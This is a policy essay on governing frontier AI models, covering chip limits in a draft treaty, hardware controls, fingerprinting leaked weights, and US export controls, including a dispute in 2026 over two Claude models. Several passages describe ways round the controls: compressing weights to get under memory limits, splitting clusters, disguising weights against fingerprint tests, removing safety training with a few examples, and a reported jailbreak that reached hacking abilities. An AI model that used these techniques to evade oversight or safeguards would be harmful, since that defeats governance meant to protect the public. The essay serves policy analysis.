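An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for instance by writing and testing code. Running a thousand agents at K3's single-user speed would require 16,800 tokens per second. At the rate the user measured with 54 requests, this would take 114 such systems, or about 1,800 chips.

The number of chips needed is probably much lower, because the user's system was not tuned for heavy use and its output was still rising at 54 requests. The arithmetic takes little of the chips' capacity. With 104 billion weights in use, each token requires about 208 billion operations, and an H100 can perform 989 trillion per second. If the system achieved only 5 percent of that speed, 71 chips could serve all thousand agents. At $31,250 per chip, the hardware would cost between $2 million and $57 million. The upper figure would deter most criminal groups, but the lower one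 might not deter a well-financed company or a small state, either of which could also rent the chips.

Some dangers depend much more than others on the number of agents running. A person who wants instructions for making a pathogen may need only one copy of the model at a modest speed, while someone trying to automate AI research or attack thousands of networks at once would want many copies. Chip controls are far better suited to preventing someone from running many copies than from running one.

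### The 16-chip limit

MIRI's draft treaty would limit unregistered clusters to the computing power and memory of 16 H100s. Owners would have 120 days to move larger clusters to declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. A model with a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each would take up 500 GB, leaving 780 GB for the cache, so anyone who could afford the chips could run the model at home without registering.

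At 1,561 GB, K3 does not fit. The user's 16 H200s are as fast as 16 H100s but have as much memory as 28 H100s, so the treaty would require this cluster to be registered. This is a side effect of the memory limit, which Scher and colleagues added to stop people from spreading an illegal training run over several small clusters, not to keep large models out of private hands.

People could get around the memory limit by compressing the model. At 3 bits per weight, K3 would take about 1,050 GB and fit on 16 H100s, probably with some loss of quality. Unsloth already offers 2-bit and 3-bit versions of the earlier Kimi model. People could instead keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which the limit on chip memory does not clearly cover. Running K3 requires reading about 52 GB of weights per token, and a good server processor can read about 460 GB per second, so the server could produce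 at most nine tokens per second. The draft lets the authorities treat hardware built for other purposes as AI chips, but treating server processors this way would bring a vast number of ordinary machines into the system.

Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit to eight H100s, but eight still have 640 GB of memory, enough for the trillion-weight model. Only a limit of six or fewer would exclude it. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They write that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, but that locating those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even the 16-chip limit would therefore be hard to enforce against a careful owner.

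Sixteen chips could also support more than small-scale use. At 5 percent of their rated speed, they could run about 230 agents on a version of K3 compressed to fit. An owner who wanted thousands of agents could put separate clusters in different buildings. Training across those sites would require very fast links, but agents only need to exchange text, which looks like any other internet traffic. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so this arrangement would be illegal, but inspectors would probably have to learn of it from purchase records or an informant.

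The draft restricts training but not inference, so it has no rule against running a leaked model for thousands of customers in a registered data center. Governments could add such a rule by giving each operator a list of approved models. The draft already allows inspectors to make operators declare what their chips are doing and to rerun part of the work to check. An operator who lied would then commit an offense whether or not the law punished possession.

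With that addition, chip controls could replace a criminal offense covering model weights for most large-scale use. Otherwise, the treaty would require operators to register their clusters but would not stop them from running the model.

### The case for controlling hardware instead

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader case against restricting open-weight models. Gomes thinks restrictions can make the world less safe if people have no supervised alternative, because they may turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where the authorities see less of what they do. Poorer countries would lose the most, since few have the hardware to train a model and many rely on ones they can download.

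Gomes cites experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents. They did this to open weights and also to a closed model through its developer's own post-training service, so banning downloads would not fully prevent it. Files are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that come from a handful of manufacturers. Gomes compares weights to the encryption software whose export the United States failed to control in the 1990s, and concludes that governments should put their controls in the hardware.

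The proposed system would build on FlexHEG, a design for chips with a tamper-resistant enclosure and a second processor that checks whether the owner is following agreed rules. Gomes would start with three rules. First, the chips would keep a signed record of every training run above some amount of computing. Second, the most capable models would run only on approved installations, so that nobody could secretly start another copy. Third, the chips would report at regular intervals, and any chip that failed to report would be limited in what it could do. A chip without an internet connection could carry a license that its owner had to renew.

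Some of Gomes's evidence does not fully support the argument. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This shows that people ignore workplace rules about chatbots, but not that they would download contraband weights and risk prosecution. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is evidence that people evade restrictions, but those restrictions were on hardware, which is what Gomes hopes to control.

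The rule tying capable models to approved installations would protect weights that have not yet leaked. An authorized developer could encrypt its model so that a stolen file would be useless without the right chips, much as MIRI suggested in 2024. But K3 is already public in a form that runs on ordinary chips, so new hardware cannot restrict its use.

Gomes accepts that old chips will work for years with few or no controls, but expects their share of the world's computing power to fall as new ones come into use. Scher and colleagues reject this reasoning because they think the danger depends on the number of uncontrolled chips, not their share. They are right about a single model, since a group with 16 old H200s, enough to run K3, can keep running it however many controlled chips other people buy. The share matters more if the concern is a project that needs much of the world's computing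 power.

The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Gomes reports that today's protected computing environments mostly run on ordinary processors, and that graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast in tests with DeepSeek models.

Gomes's proposal is also not designed to enforce a monopoly on frontier AI. The three rules would give governments a record of what people do with the hardware, without forbidding anyone to train or use any model. Gomes grants that limiting access can reduce real risks, particularly from models with extreme capabilities. A single-developer treaty would need prohibitions as well as records, which would make owners more eager to avoid the controlled chips. The prohibitions would also increase the danger that governments use an off-switch in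 the chips against critics or commercial rivals. Gomes takes this danger seriously and would require several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch.

### Smaller models

A dangerous model is much harder to control by restricting chips if it is small. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times what MIRI's treaty would allow for a new model. Its 120 billion weights take up roughly 60 GB at 4 bits each, so they fit in the 80 GB of memory on one H100. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could run 16 copies. A model can therefore exceed a limit on training compute and still run on few enough chips to stay within a limit on inference hardware.

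Research is likely to widen the gap. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in training compute, which does not directly measure how fast models shrink. If smaller models and less training data contributed equally to that fall, the number of weights would drop by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year. After about five years, a model as capable as today's trillion-weight ones would fit in the 32 GB of a high-end gaming card. This is a rough estimate, since some knowledge may be hard to fit into a small model, but it suggests that a chip limit could become obsolete within the life of a treaty.

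Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper chips account for only part of that drop. Gomes also notes that free programs already run compressed models on consumer computers, where no cloud company can see them. Gomes considers all this a reason to introduce hardware controls sooner.

But the proposed controls would miss many of these models. Gomes criticizes the European Union's AI law for relying on training compute, which leaves small models and modifications that take little compute under its thresholds. Two of the three proposed hardware rules also apply only above a compute threshold. Someone who uses a few dozen examples to strip the safeguards from a small model would stay below the first rule's threshold, and the model itself would stay below the second's. Gomes relies on safety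 tests, legal liability and international oversight to cover what the hardware rules miss, but these do little about an anonymous user with a gaming computer.

MIRI's proposed ban on research into better algorithms is meant partly to keep dangerous models off consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those machines and think it would be wrong to try. A state that made possession a crime would still have to decide whether to monitor consumer computers, because the police would have to search them to find the files.

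## Defining and recognizing a forbidden model

Police who search a computer for forbidden weights need to know which files the law covers. A legislature could define forbidden models by how much computing was used to train them, by what they can do, by who trained them, or by name.

### Training compute

Most existing rules define frontier models by training compute because the rules apply to developers, who know how much they used. The US House of Representatives bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in a 2025 US export rule. The total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

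A prosecutor without the developer's records would have to estimate the total, usually with the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than three times MIRI's limit for a new model but a thirtieth of the House bill's threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights would give a figure 18 times too high.

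An expert can work out the 37 billion active parameters from the model's layout, but the file does not contain the token count. Training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the file is the same size after one trillion tokens as after fifteen trillion. A model of V3's design crosses 10²⁴ FLOP at about 4.5 trillion tokens. Two files that look alike could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit, and the prosecutor would have to rely on the developer's records or published figures. A foreign developer might refuse to help or understate the number. An ordinary holder could look up a published figure but not check it.

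The House bill's threshold is so high that it may well miss Kimi K3, one of the most capable models that anyone can download. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so its original training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, eleven times as many as V3 used, though Moonshot's later training would also count toward the total.

Better algorithms make this worse every year. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP loses its grip quickly:

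| Years after the law | Computing needed for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP | Most capable model allowed, in FLOP at first-year efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁷ |

The House bill requires officials to review the threshold at least every two years and to consider gains in efficiency, but it only lets them raise the threshold. That may suit a law meant to spare developers whose models pose little risk. A ban on dangerous models would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and it would then cover old models too. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030 would cover V3, a 2024 model that would be far weaker than new models trained with the same amount of computing. The law could set a different limit for each year of training, but the prosecutor would then also have to prove when the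 model was trained.

### Dangerous capabilities

Legislators could instead define the forbidden model by the harm it makes possible. Such a law might be worded like the House bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

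That exclusion is sensible, but it would make a possession case very hard to try because the prosecutor would have to show that the model gives more help than a library or a search engine. Proving that would require experiments with a comparison group, and the two sides' experts would argue about their design.

Results also depend on how the testers run the model. It might fail a hacking test by itself but pass with better software around it. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can bring out harmful capabilities even in models that are relatively safe as released. A file could therefore become illegal because someone else found a better way to use it. The holder would have no practical way of knowing, since few people can run such tests and some of the tests are dangerous.

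A capability test would spare some models that a compute limit would ban needlessly. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, although one attempt with gpt-oss failed. A large model trained on filtered data might be safe to leave in private hands. But the test would also cover models whose dangerous skills are useful, such as those that find security flaws so that people can fix them.

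### Origin and name

Under a treaty with one authorized developer, the law could use a simpler definition: any frontier-scale model that someone else trained. The definition would still need a compute or capability threshold, because without one it would ban every small model in the world. It would also cover all frontier-scale models published before the treaty unless the law had a grandfather clause.

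The prosecutor would have to prove that the model was not authorized. The authorized developer could keep records of every model it had trained, and an expert could then testify that the seized file matched none of them, but a heavily altered copy of an authorized model might also match none of them. Leaked weights are even harder to classify, because the authorized developer did train them. A leaked copy may be identical to a licensed one, so the offense would have to depend on whether the holder had permission.

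Many holders could not say where their model came from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent model. The site does not verify the information uploaders provide.

A published list of named models is much easier to obey than a ban defined by compute or capability. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 from Moonshot's page knows its name and can check the list. The prosecutor has to prove only that the seized file is the listed model. The regulator would still use compute estimates and capability tests to decide which models to list, but defendants would not be expected to know the results. A list will miss new models and those trained in secret until the regulator learns of them. Investigators would also have to recognize a listed model after someone has renamed or altered it.

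### Recognizing a copy

The simplest way to recognize a forbidden model is by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, and the chance of two different files sharing one is negligible, so a match is excellent evidence that a file is a copy of a listed one. But changing a single weight, compressing the model or saving it in another format produces an unrelated hash. The regulator could list a hash for each version that Unsloth publishes, but not for versions that people make at home.

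A model fingerprint is a set of measurements that stays nearly the same when someone modifies a model but differs between models trained separately. Weights are a good basis for a fingerprint because post-training usually changes them only a little, while two developers who use the same design and data still end up with different weights because they start from different random ones.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this idea. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, whose order is arbitrary because the model starts from random values. The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, matched units tend to be in the same position, but if the models are unrelated, the matches are in random order. The test then gives the probability that such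 an orderly result would arise by chance.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design. For each of the 69 related pairs, the probability was too small for the computer to represent. One derived model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as its parent was trained on. The test did not link two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts.

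Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) study heavier modification in *AWM*. They collected 60 pairs of a parent model and its derivative, and 90 pairs of unrelated models. Each derivative had gone through one of six kinds of change, including reinforcement learning, pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. With the cutoff set to allow 1 percent false positives, their method identified all 60 derivatives. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5 out of 100.

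Merging, which mixes the weights of several models, and compression to fewer bits were not among the six. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own benchmark, includes both. It compares eight methods on 149 models, arranged in 1,937 pairs:

| Method | What it compares | Derivatives found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | 63.4% |
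| Gradient | How the model would change in training | 37.4% |
| MET | Outputs | 35.6% |
| SEF | Outputs | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | Outputs | 25.3% |
| TRAP | Outputs | 22.7% |

The two weight-based methods, PDF and HuRef, both separated compressed copies from unrelated models perfectly. With merged models, PDF was still perfect and HuRef made a few errors. But these rates depend heavily on which derivatives the testers choose. HuRef found only 87 percent of the derivatives that Zeng and colleagues collected, and half of those that had undergone extensive further training.

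Investigators who can't get a model's file need tests that use only its outputs. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that a suspect model may run as a cloud service that outsiders can only query. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results than the benchmark. Its test found 80 to 90 percent of derivatives with a limited number of queries, but 5 to 10 percent of the models it flagged were not derivatives. A positive result might justify a search for the weights, but it should not be enough to convict anyone.

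### False matches and disguises

Methods that compare models' internal activity can mistake unrelated models for related ones. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven separately trained models and found that every pair had a similarity between 0.61 and 0.80, whereas REEF treats models as unrelated if their similarity is below 0.5. When they applied REEF with a statistical correction, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-following version (0.674). This is probably because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. Tang and colleagues instead track how the activity changes from layer to layer, and they report that this method still works after fine-tuning, compression and merging.

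A perfect score in a small study also doesn't rule out errors. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, which compares samples of the weights, identified the parents of all 13 derivatives in its main test and produced no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons. The actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even a much lower rate would be a problem in a mass search. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, so a false-positive rate of one in a thousand could flag about 2,900 unrelated models. A match is far more convincing when investigators already have other evidence, such as a record that the suspect downloaded the listed model.

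The studies mostly use models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and few of these models came from people trying to hide anything. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, warn that earlier evaluations focus on fine-tuned models, which are much easier to detect, and may give a false sense of safety. A skilled person can alter a model so that it still works but some tests no longer recognize it. *SoK* describes such evasion as underexplored, and Bin Adil and Aamir say their tool isn't meant to withstand an opponent who can retrain the model on a large scale.

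Fingerprinting also requires a reference to compare against. The authorized developer can supply one for a leaked model, but investigators have none for a model trained in secret until they find the first copy. Even a perfect test could then only identify other files related to that copy.

### When a descendant stops being the forbidden model

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* counts a model as derived if someone made it by modifying another model, for example through post-training or compression, instead of training it from scratch. If the law adopted that definition, a descendant would count as the forbidden model no matter how much it had been changed. That would be odd when the descendant is much smaller. Zeng and colleagues could still recognize a model with one billion weights as a descendant of one with eight billion, but nobody would expect the smaller model to be as dangerous.

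A better test would be the listed model's share of the total computing used to train a descendant. In the earlier example of post-training a 100-billion-weight model, 99.9 percent of the computing went into the original run. Even for the derivative trained on 750 billion further tokens, the original run accounts for about 73 percent. If the law covered any descendant for which that share was more than half, the owner could avoid it only by using as much computing as the original developer did. For a frontier-scale model, that would break the training ban anyway. The regulator could then exempt descendants too small or too weak to matter. However, the prosecutor would again need token counts that aren't in the model file.

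Merged models need a different measure, because mixing weights takes almost no computing. Bin Adil and Aamir can often recover the recipe. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models in published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 percent, they estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. But if the law covered merges with at least a 30 percent share of a listed model, and only the third parent were listed, Monarch would be covered under the published recipe and not under the estimate. Their tool also did not certify Monarch as a merge, because two of the parents were so alike and the merging method had added so much noise.

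Adapters are also hard to classify, because an adapter does nothing without the original model and may contain none of the listed weights. A legislature that wanted to ban adapters would have to do so explicitly.

Distillation is even harder to detect from a model's weights. If a developer trains a new model from scratch on a listed model's answers, the two have no weights in common. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the new model as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no comparison of weights can detect the link. The excellent results that *SoK* reports on distilled models show only that the tests recognized the model each one started from. Its example from DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was trained on R1's answers but began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and the benchmark lists it as a descendant of Qwen. If R1 were on the list and Qwen were not, a weight fingerprint would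 not identify the model as forbidden.

Banning every model that had learned from a listed model's outputs would be much too broad. Text from popular models is all over the internet, so other developers train on some of it unintentionally. A legislature could instead punish people who deliberately distill a listed model, meaning they train a "student" model to imitate it. The regulator could also list a dangerous student separately. Possessing an unlisted student would stay legal, even if it had learned some of the listed model's abilities.

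### A schedule of listed models

A law could list forbidden models in a schedule, as drug laws list controlled substances. Each entry would need the model's name and version, the hashes of its known files, a reference fingerprint, the score that counts as a match, and a statement of which descendants it covers. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, which suggests the list could stay fairly short, even with later releases, if it covered derivatives by a general rule instead of naming each one.

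A leaked model that never had a public name would be identified mainly by its fingerprint. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints take up about 1.5 megabytes each, so a regulator could publish one without publishing the model. Their tool checks a model with seven billion weights in about two minutes, so holders could realistically find out what they have. Publishing the fingerprint would also let people test whether they had disguised a copy well enough to avoid detection. The regulator could keep another test secret, as long as it disclosed that test to the defense in any trial that relied on it.

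The authorized developer should not control the list, because it would be outlawing its rivals' products. A separate treaty body could propose entries, but each member would need an authority of its own to adopt them, because national courts apply national law. The House bill's procedure for raising its compute threshold offers a starting point. A Commerce Department official would make the change by regulation after public comment. The change could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication, and it would apply only to obligations arising from then on.

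That delay is reasonable for a rule about companies but too long for a file that is spreading. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3, so even if a regulator had finalized a listing the day K3 came out, a stronger model would have been available before the listing took effect. An emergency listing could bind publishers and hosts at once and expire after a few months unless the regulator completed the full procedure, but people who already had the model would need time to hear of the listing and delete their copies.

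The developer and lawful users should be able to challenge the listing in court, for instance by showing that the compute estimate was wrong or that the capability tests were unsound. The regulator should have to publish its reasons and review each entry periodically. In a criminal trial, the defendant could separately contest whether the seized file is the listed model or a covered descendant.

A dispute between two companies shows why tests of whether one model derives from another need agreed procedures. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the numbers. A criminal court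 would need a laboratory with legal permission to keep reference copies of the listed models, and the defendant's expert would need permission to repeat the test there.

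## Export and import controls on weights

Export controls, the oldest rules for dangerous software, restrict where a file may go. The US government applied them to encryption programs in the 1990s, wrote a rule on AI weights in January 2025 that it soon abandoned, and used them against two commercial models in June 2026. None of these measures made it a crime for an American just to keep a file.

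### How an export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American goods, software and technology, including those with both civilian and military uses. According to Reason, whether an exporter needs permission depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user.

Suppose an engineer at an American company wants to send the weights of an unpublished model to a colleague in India. She first checks the Commerce Control List, which describes each item, usually by technical measurements, and gives the reasons for controlling it. A country chart shows whether those reasons apply to India. If they do, she needs a license unless an exception fits. She may need one even for an unlisted item if the recipient is on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and institutions, or if she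 knows the item will end up in, say, a missile program. If she applies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions. If she willfully sends the weights without a required license, she faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties on exporters who didn't know they were breaking the rules.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. An international project in the United States would need a license or an exemption for each foreign scientist who could read the weights. A treaty could exempt all the project's staff.

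The regulations don't require a license to keep a file, and the closest they come to a possession offense is General Prohibition Ten. It forbids people to store, use, buy or pass on a controlled item if they know that someone has exported it illegally. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain Huawei AI chips anywhere in the world could break this rule, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary license. The same reasoning could apply to leaked weights if they were a controlled item. Someone in London who stored a model, knowing that a thief had sent it there from California, might be committing an offense under American law. The rule probably would not apply to someone in Ohio whose copy had never left the United States.

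### Encryption in the 1990s

Until late 1996, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a license from the State Department, and exporting it without one could bring ten years in prison. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Others put it on American servers, and people abroad soon had copies. In 1993, federal officials began investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported the program, although he himself had not sent it to anyone overseas. They dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, so no court decided whether putting a file online amounted to exporting it.

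US export controls on encryption software did not cover printed books. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could mail abroad. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. This would not work for a large model, because at 3,000 characters a page, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fill more than 500 million pages.

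Companies mostly obeyed the controls. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a browser with 128-bit encryption keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to buy encryption from someone else, and American software companies lobbied hard against the rules.

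The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996, while courts were considering whether source code is protected speech. From January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without a review, as long as they emailed the government a copy or the web address. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. In 2021, BIS dropped the email requirement for most published code.

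The controls never kept PGP in the United States, but for most of a decade they weakened the encryption in products that ordinary people used abroad. Export law can evidently slow down a large company far more easily than a hobbyist. The controls suit weights better than encryption in one respect, because few organizations can train a frontier model, whereas competent programmers anywhere could write encryption software from published mathematics. An American license requirement could therefore keep an unpublished American model scarce for a while if the model stayed secure, but it could not restrict a model that a Chinese company had already put online.

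### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights in January 2025, its last week in office. Its Framework for AI Diffusion added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The framework sorted countries into three tiers, with China and Russia in the third. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export the weights to third-tier countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in first-tier countries could store them, and only in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains.

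The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since an adversary could download the better model. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time a more powerful model was published. Gomes points out that the rule left most open-source AI development outside the export control system.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation," and in practice the controls on weights never took effect. Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. The Harvard Law Review essay treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

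### Why published material is exempt

The Diffusion Rule's exemption for open weights was consistent with the wider export regulations, which generally exclude technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Harvard Law Review traces this exclusion to the First Amendment value of free access to information. The exclusion is also practical, because a license requirement is useful only if it keeps something from a foreign buyer, and American officials cannot stop the Chinese government from downloading a file from a public website.

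Under the Diffusion Rule, a company would have needed permission to send its weights to many individual foreign customers but not to publish them to the whole world, a perverse result for anyone trying to contain a model. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a license for publication itself, but free-speech law would be an obstacle. According to a Just Security article, controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse.

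If a thief posts an authorized developer's model weights on BitTorrent, anyone can download them, and a defendant could argue that the weights are now "published" and no longer subject to export control. The argument might fail, since the thief had no right to publish them, but a treaty state would be wise not to rely on that. Its law could state that unauthorized publication does not lift the control.

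### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic saying it needed a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had previously regulated the chips used for AI, but according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), it had never applied export controls to a model.

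The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that certain exports now require a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. This letter was new in that it covered every foreigner in the world.

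The order concerned foreigners and took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government's concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned officials about a method of reaching the models' unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. But Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the method to consist essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same ones. Lutnick's letter contained no details that would settle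 the disagreement.

#### Whether access is an export

Nobody outside Anthropic had received its weights. Users sent text to its servers and got text back, which probably did not amount to exporting a model.

BIS's earlier guidance supported that doubt. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website. Members of Congress had also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

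The deemed export rules caused further difficulty. In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from the model as a release of the model.

Supporters of the order could reply that export controls have always covered intangible technology. Loveless makes this case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* and describes a frontier model as exactly the kind of dual-use capability that export controls exist to govern. The government could also argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer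 runs, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that individual answers might be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to make a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But the letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.

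Lutnick's choice of legal provisions was also odd. One concerns military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, so it gives little support to a rule against Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The critics had the better argument on the law as it stood, mainly because BIS had told companies for years that remote access was not an export. The policy arguments are more evenly balanced. Another Just Security article notes that someone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it and study it. A user with only remote access can do none of that, but working attack code is just as dangerous whether the attacker generated it remotely or with their own copy of the weights.

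#### How the dispute ended

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. Three days later, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the order for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. In the letter granting the exemption, he credited Anthropic with significant progress in addressing the risks, according to Fortune (2026).

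On June 30, the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick saying that exports, including deemed exports, no longer required a license. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for security risks and address them. The company restored access on July 1, 19 days after the order. The withdrawal removed the order that Legion wanted struck down, but it did not settle whether access is an export.

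It also gave developers a strong reason to cooperate. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government advanced models before releasing them. HSF Kramer (2026) calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'", since the government can threaten immediate export controls. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead add a temporary entry to its control list, specifying the technical thresholds that concern it. Developers would then know in advance when they needed a license.

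Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order drove customers toward open models, which no government can switch off. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive license and advertised that any business could download it. The model must have been nearly finished by then, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and the advertising. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open models made up under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have had other causes, mainly price. But a foreign bank that lost access to Fable overnight would have learned that depending on it was risky.

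Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect on American laboratories. They argue that the order locked out most of the engineers at these laboratories, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. But many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them.

### Chokepoints

The June order stopped both models within hours because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order might have ended its own service, but users with copies could have kept running the models. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish their weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

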